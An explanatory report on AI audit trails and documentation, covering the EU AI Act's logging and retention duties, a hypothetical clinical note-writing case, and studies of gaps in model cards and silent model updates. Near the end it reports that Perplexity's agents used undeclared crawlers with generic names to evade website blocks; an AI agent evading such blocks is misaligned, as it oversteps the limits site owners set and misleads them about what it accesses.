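# What Audit Trails and Documentation Can Reveal About AI System Behaviour

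## What are audit trails and documentation, and what is each meant to show?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions about a system, kept by an organisation so that others can later check what happened and who authorised it. Documentation is a written description of a system's purpose, data, tests, known limits and approvals. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) produce both, partly because the law requires some of them to and partly because engineers cannot easily repair a system without knowing its history. The organisation that supplies an AI system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it in its own work is its deployer. When a hospital buys a note-writing tool from a software vendor, for example, the vendor is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and each holds records that the other lacks.

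### Records from a system and records about it

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish between records *from* an algorithmic system and records *about* it. Records from the system describe how it ran, including how people used it, what they did through its interface, and what the model returned. Many of these are logs, which software writes automatically while the system runs. A single task can produce many log entries, especially when the system is an agent, which works through several steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a database. The linked entries for one task, from the request to the result, make up a trace.

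Records about the system cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. They include design notes, test datasets, risk assessments and staff training manuals. Roughly, these records concern what should happen, and much investigative work consists of comparing them with records from the system, which concern what did happen.

Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive recording, which software does automatically, from active recording, where a person has to type something in, such as the note a programmer attaches to a code change. People mostly have to record reasons actively. A hospital's software can register that a doctor accepted a draft at 14:32, but nobody will later know why unless the doctor wrote down the reason.

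The same paper includes a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. 87% worked in organisations that recorded information about the system automatically, and 47% in organisations that kept some records by hand, most often about system design and updates. When asked why their organisations kept records, 74% named monitoring or improving the system's performance and 31% named legal or regulatory compliance. The respondents came from an online panel and most had five years' experience or less, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, the gap between 74% and 31% fits the idea that most logs are kept to help a system run well. Someone who later investigates a different question has to work with the records that were saved for that purpose.

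### Who gives an account to whom

Records alone do not make anyone accountable. Chappidi and colleagues use a model of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch public administration scholar who was writing about the institutions of the European Union. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine to bad publicity. The consequences need not occur, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

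By this test, transparency is not enough for accountability. A company that posts a description of its model online has informed the public, but no particular body has to read it, and nobody gains the right to question the company about what it left out.

Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: parliaments and other political bodies, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups or clients. They want different information and apply different standards, which he calls the problem of many eyes. A court may ask whether a hospital met its legal duty, while a medical tribunal asks whether one doctor met the standards of the profession. Forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A forum can avoid this by holding the whole organisation responsible. To judge individuals by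 what each did, which Bovens considers morally better, it needs records that link acts to people.

### From bookkeeping to algorithms

Bovens, following earlier work by Dubnick, traces accountability to literal accounting in England in 1085, when William I required property holders to give a count of what they owned and royal agents listed it all in the Domesday Books. Subjects then answered to the king, but today accountability mostly means that authorities answer to citizens.

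Computer security kept the bookkeepers' language for audit trails. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), published by the National Computer Security Center, defines an audit trail in its glossary as a set of records that helps in "tracing from original transactions forward to related records and reports", or backward from a report to the transactions behind it. The Center, which set computer-security standards for the US federal government, was concerned about intruders and dishonest insiders. Each entry had to include the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded, and the trail had to be detailed enough to link an action to the person or process responsible. Users also had to know that the trail existed for it to deter them.

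This kind of audit trail suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a user opened a file and whether the rules allowed it. AI systems add a difficulty, because an authorised user can get a wrong output from an approved system even when the log entry is flawless.

Two related ideas from research on algorithms, traceability and reviewability, combine records produced by a system with records about it. Traceability, as Kroll describes it in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Reviewability treats an automated decision as a process that starts well before the decision and continues after it, and involves working out what records each technical and organisational part of that process should leave.

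### Snapshots and trails

The best-known form of AI documentation is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. The card names the developer, date and version, lists intended uses and uses to avoid, and reports test results broken down by group, such as age or skin type. They had in mind commercial face recognition systems that had made more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women, which came to light only once the systems were in use. A datasheet is a similar record for a dataset. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), it covers the dataset's motivation, composition, collection process and possible biases. A system card describes a model together with the safeguards around it.

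Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, call such documents snapshots. They summarise a model or system as it stood at one release and are often compiled by hand from internal notes. Mitchell and colleagues' card has a field for how a version differs from earlier ones, but a series of cards can still omit what an organisation changed between two releases and who agreed to it.

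The gaps matter because an AI system's behaviour depends on much more than its model. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists seven things that shape it: the source code, the model version, the instructions to the model, the settings for retrieving documents, the definitions of its tools, the runtime configuration and the environment. The last six can change while the source code stays the same. If a deployer rewrites the instructions, for example, the model card will still be accurate, but a reader will learn less about the system from it than before.

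An audit trail is meant to fill those gaps. For a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text, Ojewale and colleagues define an audit trail as a tamper-evident record, in order of time, of what happened to the model over its life and what people decided about it. It should connect technical choices with the people in the organisation who answer for them. "Tamper-evident" means that a reader can detect later changes to the record. The technical side includes data versions, configurations and evaluations. The organisational side includes owners, approvals, limits on where the system may operate, waivers (permissions to depart from a standard control) and attestations (signed statements that somebody did something, such as a review).

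They want the trail to span every stage from training data to incident response, in a format that authorized auditors can search. Decisions and the reasons for them belong in the same sequence as the technical events. Engineers already have tools that log training settings and code versions in detail, but these often leave out who approved a change and why.

One respondent to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues described people who made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then reversed the changes once the audit was over. A snapshot from the day of the audit would have looked fine, but a continuous trail that logged every edit would have contained both the change and the reversal. Such a trail takes work to set up. Ojewale and colleagues have written a small open-source software library to demonstrate that it is feasible, but that demonstration is still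 some way from a working trail in a hospital's live systems.

### The NoteAssist case and six questions

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the argument for trails with a hypothetical health system that deploys NoteAssist, an assistant that drafts visit summaries and suggests follow-up plans for primary care clinicians. A vendor fine-tunes an existing language model for the task by training it further on visit notes and discharge summaries stripped of patients' identities. The health system's clinical leaders and informatics committee read evaluation reports on the quality and safety of NoteAssist's notes and approve a limited rollout in adult primary care. They put in writing that clinicians will review and edit every suggestion. Whenever a clinician closes a visit, NoteAssist drafts a summary and a follow-up section, which the clinician can accept, edit or overwrite.

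Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of cases with late follow-up of abnormal lab results or scans. Clinicians had used NoteAssist in many of them. That alone proves little, since a tool that drafts most notes will also have been used in most cases with bad outcomes. The office opens a review to find out whether NoteAssist omitted recommendations, applied templates to patients they did not fit, or made clinicians too ready to accept its default plans.

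In Bovens's terms, the safety office is a forum facing "many hands": the vendor, the supplier of the underlying model, the committee, the staff who configured the records software, and the clinicians who signed the notes. The evidence may be just as scattered, across vendor documents, configuration settings, engineers' tracking tools and email threads.

The office needs to answer six increasingly difficult questions. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen (2015), who describes accountability as involving establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards to conduct. The first four questions cover these tasks, and the last two concern change over time.

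1. What happened? For each affected visit the office needs the version of NoteAssist then running, the prompt template (the standing instructions that frame each request) and the settings behind the follow-up section, the draft itself, and the note that the clinician signed. Even this can fail. In a software pipeline that Azarang describes, the field that should have identified the system under evaluation was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and none of the pipeline's own checks flagged it.

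2. Who authorised it? The committee approved a limited rollout, and use later spread beyond the early adopters. Somebody may have approved the expansion, or nobody. Azarang sets out what a sound authorisation requires: it came from a person entitled to give it, it covers the system actually in use and the right scope, and it stands in the right order in time to the evidence. An investigator can check all of that without learning how carefully the committee read the evidence.

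3. Why did the system do it? Suppose a draft leaves out a repeat scan. A changed template could produce that omission, and so could a gap in the fine-tuning data or a scan result that never reached the model. A trail puts events in order, but as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, order does not establish cause.

4. Was it right? Here the office needs ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which to judge an output. For NoteAssist that means the follow-up this patient ought to have had, and when. Somebody with clinical training has to read the chart to work that out, and two such people may disagree.

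5. Is the system's behaviour changing? Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy. The delays surfaced months after rollout, which would fit a system that has got worse. It would fit equally well with a fault that was there from the first day while reports slowly piled up.

6. Are people using it differently? Reliance is how far people act on an AI output without checking it themselves. A clinician who rewrote half of every draft in the first week may by the sixth month be signing most of them as they stand, perhaps because the drafts are good, perhaps because the clinic is busy. NoteAssist could run throughout on the same version and the same settings, and patients would still have less protection than the committee assumed when it approved the rollout.

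## What must be recorded by law, and what limits the keeping of records?

The safety office in the NoteAssist case can only use records that somebody kept, and in many places the vendor and the hospital would largely decide for themselves what to keep. The European Union has tried to set a general minimum through its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to write documentation, produce logs, keep both for a set time, monitor how the systems perform after sale and report serious incidents. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, see a persistent gap between the Act's requirements and the concrete checks that would demonstrate compliance. Logging is one example, because the Act requires logs but, for most systems, does not list what they should contain.

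### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and remote biometric identification (picking faces out of a crowd, for example). Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices and toys. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

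The main duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems
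- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products
- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities

The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards. Without them, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before any benchmark was finished.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although this exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. According to a recital to the Omnibus, the date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027, leave the design alone, and go on selling new copies without ever adding the logging that the Act requires. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so it matters what counts as a significant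 change. Replacing the underlying model probably does. Rewriting the prompt template is harder to classify, even though it can alter the outputs just as much.

These duties might not apply to NoteAssist. Annex III does not list drafting visit notes, and software that only drafts text may not be a medical device. Suggesting follow-up plans for individual patients makes NoteAssist more likely to count as one. If it did, and device law required an outside assessment, the duties would start in August 2028.

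### Technical documentation

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market, and must keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities enough information to check this. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's intended purpose and version, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin and preparation of the training data, accuracy for the groups on whom the system will be used, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also describe the relevant changes it has made over the system's life. Under Article 18, it must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

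This is considerably more than a model card contains, and the entry on changes addresses part of the complaint by Ojewale and colleagues that documentation consists of snapshots. But the provider judges which changes are relevant, and the entry covers only the provider's own changes, so the file does not record when a hospital rewrites its local settings. The Act also does not give the public a right to read the file.

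The Omnibus lets smaller companies meet the duty with a simplified form, which the Commission must design and assessors must accept. For regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in those cases. Those articles cover documentation, logging and retention, so a medical-device maker does not yet know exactly how much it will have to log. For machinery, the Commission must instead add matching requirements, including one on keeping logs, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

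### Automatic logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's online guide, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. A good log may also let an outsider reconstruct a single decision, but Article 12 does not list this as a purpose.

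For most systems, the article does not list the events to be logged. *Record-keeping*, from the appliedAI Institute, notes the Act's lack of specific guidance on what data to record and suggests suitable engineering practices. A provider might log the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, watch for drift, and give every dataset and training run a unique identifier so that an engineer can trace a faulty output back to the data behind the model. These are sensible choices, but a provider that logged only times, error codes and version numbers could also argue that it met the article's requirements. For NoteAssist, such a log could show that version 2.1 produced a draft at 14:32, but it would not contain the draft itself.

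Remote biometric identification is the exception, because its logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data behind each match, and the identities of the people who verified the result under Article 14's rules on human oversight. Somebody investigating a wrongful stop could therefore retrieve the image that triggered it. The logs need not include input data from searches that found no match, so the mandatory records cannot show how often the system missed a face it should have recognised.

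Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, with the same condition. Depending on where the software runs, the vendor may hold all the logs and the hospital none, or the other way round.

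The six-month period for logs is also much shorter than the ten years for documentation. Three years after rollout, an investigator may have a full description of how a system was supposed to work but no log of what it did. In the NoteAssist case, the logs of the earliest affected visits could be close to deletion by the time the safety office opens its review.

### Monitoring and incident reports

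Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Some of this data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and tell the provider about risks. The Act lets the provider choose what to measure and how often. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for the plan. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the Commission now has to issue only guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027, and that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan.

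Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's consolidated *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

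The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not do so in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a provider to preserve the system as it was at the time of the incident. But the rule refers to investigations, so it is less clear that it would prevent a routine update in the same week.

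Article 73 does not specify how strong the evidence of a causal link must be or which logs the provider should submit with its report. The Commission had to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 and published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law has its own channel for reporting harm to patients. If NoteAssist were a device, its provider would report the delayed follow-ups through that channel.

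The Omnibus postponed only part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site, lists Article 73, the reporting duty, as applying from 2 August 2026. But the postponed part includes the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and older systems are mostly exempt, so the duty seems unlikely to have much effect before December 2027. A similar duty already applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models. Latham & Watkins point out in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* that the draft guidance does not cover this second duty.

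### The two logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. There are two candidate standards for logging, but providers cannot yet rely on either for that presumption.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is still a draft. It went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the target date for that stage. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, which would leave providers of Annex III systems about six months to apply it.

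The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and that neither standard was final. The German standards body DIN now lists the project as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international text has been published or soon will be, but DIN still marks the European version as a final draft. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

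CEN's draft gives some idea of how the gap in Article 12 will close. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. This is useful because NoteAssist's suspected fault is an omission, but software can log an omission only if somebody has specified beforehand what should be there. Under the draft, the provider chooses which events to log by analysing hazardous situations, and continually reassesses that choice. A provider that never considered clinicians' over-reliance a hazard would have no reason to log anything about it.

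The draft defines traceability fairly narrowly. The logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. NoteAssist could pass that check even if it drafted a poor follow-up plan, as long as it was the approved version and the patient was of the kind it was intended for.

### The United States and the Singapore Consensus

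The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 12, and record-keeping duties come from sector and state rules. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient data. It applies whether or not the system uses AI, and hospitals choose which events to record, much as providers do under Article 12. Since 1 October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU minimum for logs. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

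There is international agreement on the principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents lists ten principles for managing their risks. Auditability is third, after giving an agent only the access it needs and making its identity traceable. The document sets research priorities and is not binding. It adds that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The EU Act assigns logs to a provider and a deployer, but many agents involve more parties, so the trace of one task may be split among several companies that have no duty to combine their parts.

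### Privacy, secrecy and deletion

Other laws encourage organisations to keep fewer records. Chappidi and colleagues name three principles common to data protection law in many countries. Purpose limitation allows an organisation to use records only for specific purposes, data minimisation allows it to record only what those purposes need, and storage limitation requires it to delete records when they are no longer needed. An organisation that is unsure what a later investigation will need is tempted to log everything and narrow the scope afterwards, which risks breaching all three.

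The AI Act does not set aside these principles. The Omnibus restates that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, and Article 19 allows that law to override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their data erased, unless a legal obligation requires an organisation to process it. But Article 12 does not list which events to log, which lets providers log too little and also weakens the case for logging more. A hospital, for example, would struggle to show that the Act obliges it to keep a patient's full note in a prompt log when a coded reference might do.

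Deleting data to protect privacy can also destroy evidence. Chappidi and colleagues cite a police face recognition system in South Wales where images of people it had not recognised were deleted for privacy, which later hindered attempts to assess the system's fairness. The Omnibus raises a similar problem for bias testing. A provider may, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The provider must also record why it needed the data, but a later auditor could not use that record to repeat the test.

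Trade secrets also limit record-keeping. One practitioner in a survey by Chappidi and colleagues worried that leaked records "could help our competitors and our clients competitors". The worry is reasonable for AI systems, because a complete trace with prompt templates and retrieval settings comes close to describing how the product works. The Act addresses this mainly by restricting who can see the records. Authorities have a duty of confidentiality and can demand source code only when documents and tests have proved insufficient. When the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, brings a case, the Omnibus lets the company see the file on negotiated terms that protect business secrets, but the Office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for refusing a regulator, though deployers, patients and researchers have much less leverage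 to obtain records.

A trace can also disappear because of a contract. Some suppliers of language models delete customers' prompts and outputs after a short period, and some offer terms under which they store nothing. Customers often want this because a supplier cannot leak data it does not hold. But Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. If NoteAssist sends its requests to an outside model on such terms, the vendor has to save each request and response itself, or nobody will have them. Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring the vendor of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus has added fines for breaking this rule. The vendor could use that agreement to secure logs if it raises the matter before signing.

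### How recording changes the work it records

The difficulty so far has been records that are never made or are later deleted. Chappidi and colleagues raise another, which is that keeping records changes what people do. They build on Philip Agre, who in 1993 used "capture" to mean reorganising work so that computers can track it. Agre identified five phases, which the clinicians using NoteAssist can illustrate. The hospital studies how a clinician reviews a draft (analysis). It breaks the review into units that software can recognise, such as opening, editing and accepting (articulation). It makes clinicians work through those units (imposition) and installs the means to record them (instrumentation). Then it stores and analyses the results, and perhaps adjusts the units (elaboration).

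A log leaves out any work that does not fit the units it records. For example, checking a draft against the patient's chart is mental work that requires no click, so the log has no entry for it. Clinicians also learn which actions are logged, and may begin to work with the log in mind.

Chappidi and colleagues use the term *accountability capture* for the reshaping of systems and work to produce records for accountability, together with the effects that follow. In their example, an employer counts entry-card taps to enforce a rule on working in the office. Some employees respond by "coffee badging": tapping in, staying briefly and leaving. Amazon reacted by requiring visits of at least two hours, which calls for tracking departures too. A tap was at first decent evidence that somebody had come in to work, but it became partly evidence of how employees had responded to the counting.

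Chappidi and colleagues designed their survey to see whether such effects occur. They recruited 400 working professionals with software experience through the online panel, Prolific, and screened them for people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems until they had 100 full responses. Percentages come from multiple-choice questions, most of which allowed several answers, and smaller counts come from comments that the researchers grouped by theme. The main results on the effects of recording were:

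| Response | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping had changed their organisation | 58% |
| Records served to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Employees had tried to push back against or evade recording | 23% |
| Employees had changed their behaviour after recording began | 22% |
| The organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details | 16% |
| The organisation had to record things it would prefer not to | 16% |

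Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive. One wrote that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Others described colleagues who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Chappidi and colleagues list quieter ways people may resist, such as entering an event late, putting it in a more favourable category, avoiding activities that leave a record, or falsifying an entry.

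The 23% is the share of respondents who knew of some attempt at evasion where they worked, not the share of employees who evade. Colleagues are least likely to notice evasion that succeeds, so the true share of affected workplaces could be higher. The survey did not compare records with what people had done, so it does not measure how far resistance distorts the records. It does give investigators reason to ask who knew about the logging and what they stood to lose by it. Nearly half of respondents reported that records were also used to manage staff performance, so employees had some reason to be wary.

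There was also confusion about the law. One respondent believed that the GDPR and other regulations "require endless retention of business activity records". Other laws do require some business records to be kept for long periods, but the GDPR's storage limitation principle limits how long personal data can be kept.

### Recording less, restricting access, deleting on schedule

Selective recording follows most directly from data minimisation. The organisation decides which questions a forum is likely to ask and logs what would answer them. This also saves money, because some mobile apps, according to Chappidi and colleagues, generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. They recommend checking regularly that the recorded units still describe the work properly. But somebody must guess the questions in advance. If the hospital's safety office discovers in month six that it needs the text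 of the original drafts, it can start logging them, but it cannot recover the drafts from month one.

Tiered access keeps more of the record but limits who can read it. The Act already works roughly like this. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, can see the technical documentation. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through those authorities when their work requires it. A hospital could similarly let managers see totals and let only the safety office see, during an open review, which clinician accepted which draft. For staff who fear surveillance, this is probably better than thinner logs, provided they believe the restriction will hold. Chappidi and colleagues suggest formal policies against using such records to monitor workers.

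Fixed retention periods make deletion predictable and make it harder to explain away a deletion just after a complaint. Choosing the period is difficult because a wrongly rejected job applicant may complain within weeks, while a missed scan can take years to cause visible harm. CEN's draft handles this better than the Act's flat minimum because, where a possible harm is irreversible, it requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. An organisation can also delete in stages, for instance by keeping the full text of drafts for a year and the version, settings and times for much longer.

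Companies also need a way to suspend any deletion schedule. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. This power covers the systems that the Office supervises, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms. The order can preserve only records that still exist when the company receives it.

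## How complete and accurate is the documentation that organisations publish?

People without the legal power to demand logs have to start with the documents that companies and governments publish, such as model cards, system cards and public registers. These documents may omit relevant information, describe an older version of the system, or conflict with how the system behaves in tests. Researchers have mostly measured omissions, because they can count empty fields without access to the system.

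### What companies leave out

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have graded AI companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time, and companies could then contest their scores. A company earned a point by disclosing enough on a topic or, in some cases, by admitting that it lacked the information and naming who had it. A point does not mean that anyone checked the disclosure against the model.

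The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The averages for selected topics give an idea of which fields companies fill in:

| Topic | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Safeguards and guidance for those who build on the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release (terms of use, change log, versions) | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
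| Capabilities | 40% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Impact (who uses the model, and in which products) | 29% |
| Computing power used in training | 26% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Properties of the training data | 15% |

Companies are fairly open about the rules for using their models, but much less open about how they made them or what happened after release. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, but only four published results from pre-release risk tests alongside the model. None adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from material the model had already seen.

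The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues replaced or revised all but 9 of the index's indicators and scored a different set of companies. They also compiled reports for six companies that did not submit one, and these scored about half as much as the reports companies wrote themselves. A company's low score may therefore partly reflect that it did not submit a report. Still, some companies clearly stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024 OpenAI named its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training dataset, but neither company disclosed this in 2025.

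Documentation of agents has a similar gap. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, relying on public material and correspondence with developers. They found no information for 17% of all fields and 56% of the safety fields (135 of 240). They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than just for the underlying model. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found ample information on capabilities but little on safety.

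Twelve of the 30 agents gave users no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when they reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs. A hospital choosing between such products would have to ask each vendor whether it provides traces.

Smaller open models, whose files anyone can download, usually come with a model card on the sharing site Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 of these cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, roughly 60% covered uses to avoid, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found much larger gaps, with about 81% of models lacking the details that belong in the card's section on the model.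 The two papers used different samples and different standards, and a card can name an architecture but omit nearly everything else about the model.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that model cards concentrate on model details, training data and intended use, and are weak on limitations and evaluation procedures. A card can report an accuracy figure without describing the test that produced it. Cards that cover training data may also lack detail, because naming a dataset is much easier than documenting it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

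### Documents that describe an older system

A complete document can still describe the wrong version of a system. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host other companies' models. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get, without corresponding public disclosure. The provider may have changed the model itself, or only the instructions, safety filters or routing around it.

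A model's name can also stay the same when the model changes. Software requests a model by name, and some names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Customers could have followed the changes by reading its release notes. But if NoteAssist's vendor had built on that alias, the model name in its code and paperwork would have stayed the same throughout.

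Abraham and Bucknall tried to connect the latest safety evaluation from each of nine providers to the model the provider was serving. They checked whether the document named an exact version, whether customers could still request that version, and whether the document explained the tests well enough for an outsider to repeat them. They found no way, at any of the nine, to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the document.

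Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, so a lack of testing was not the cause. In its system card for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI does not specify in the card which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest, stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released version, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions. Customers still have to trust Anthropic that the model they are getting is the one in the card.

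A change log could help, and all 13 companies in the transparency index earned the point for having one. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers they studied kept one, mostly to announce new models and prices. Fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

None of this proves that any particular system card is out of date. Abraham and Bucknall saw only public material, and one person did the scoring, though a colleague audited the evidence. But the missing link is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator who noted the code can later check whether the host is still serving the same files.

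Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a change should require new paperwork. A provider that changed its system's instructions or filters would have to disclose the change within a fixed period. If the system's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shifted beyond a threshold, the provider would have to update its documentation. A new dangerous capability would require a full re-evaluation. These rules are more precise than the "significant change" test in the EU's exemption for older systems. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could still tune their systems to the fixed prompts while behaviour elsewhere changed.

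### Documents that tests contradict

The clearest contradictions come from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Researchers tested the identity of 24 model endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) by comparing their responses with those of the official model. DeepSeek-Reasoner from one service and GPT-4o-mini from another failed this test and did far worse than the official models on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A hospital that bought from such a reseller could have an accurate system card for the official model while using a different one.

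Some endpoints, however, failed the identity test with no immediate loss of accuracy. Across all 24 endpoints, failing the test did not predict lower accuracy, and a marginal link appeared only after the researchers excluded three of them. A customer who checked only the quality of the answers could therefore miss a substitution.

Staufer and colleagues describe a case in which outside evidence contradicted a company's own documentation. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser agent, publishes the names that its software gives when it visits websites, so that site owners can recognise and block it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names and evaded blocks. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant and need not follow the rules that sites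 set for crawlers. Even if that is right, the published list was incomplete, and a site owner who blocked every name on it would have wrongly believed that Perplexity's software was shut out.

A published claim can have weak evidence behind it even if nothing contradicts it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 17 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original, seven of them from official model cards or blogs. It describes none of the claims as false and several as very probably correct. But a reader of a model card would have no easy way to notice when the evaluation offered for a correct claim does not support it.

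### Three years of US federal inventories

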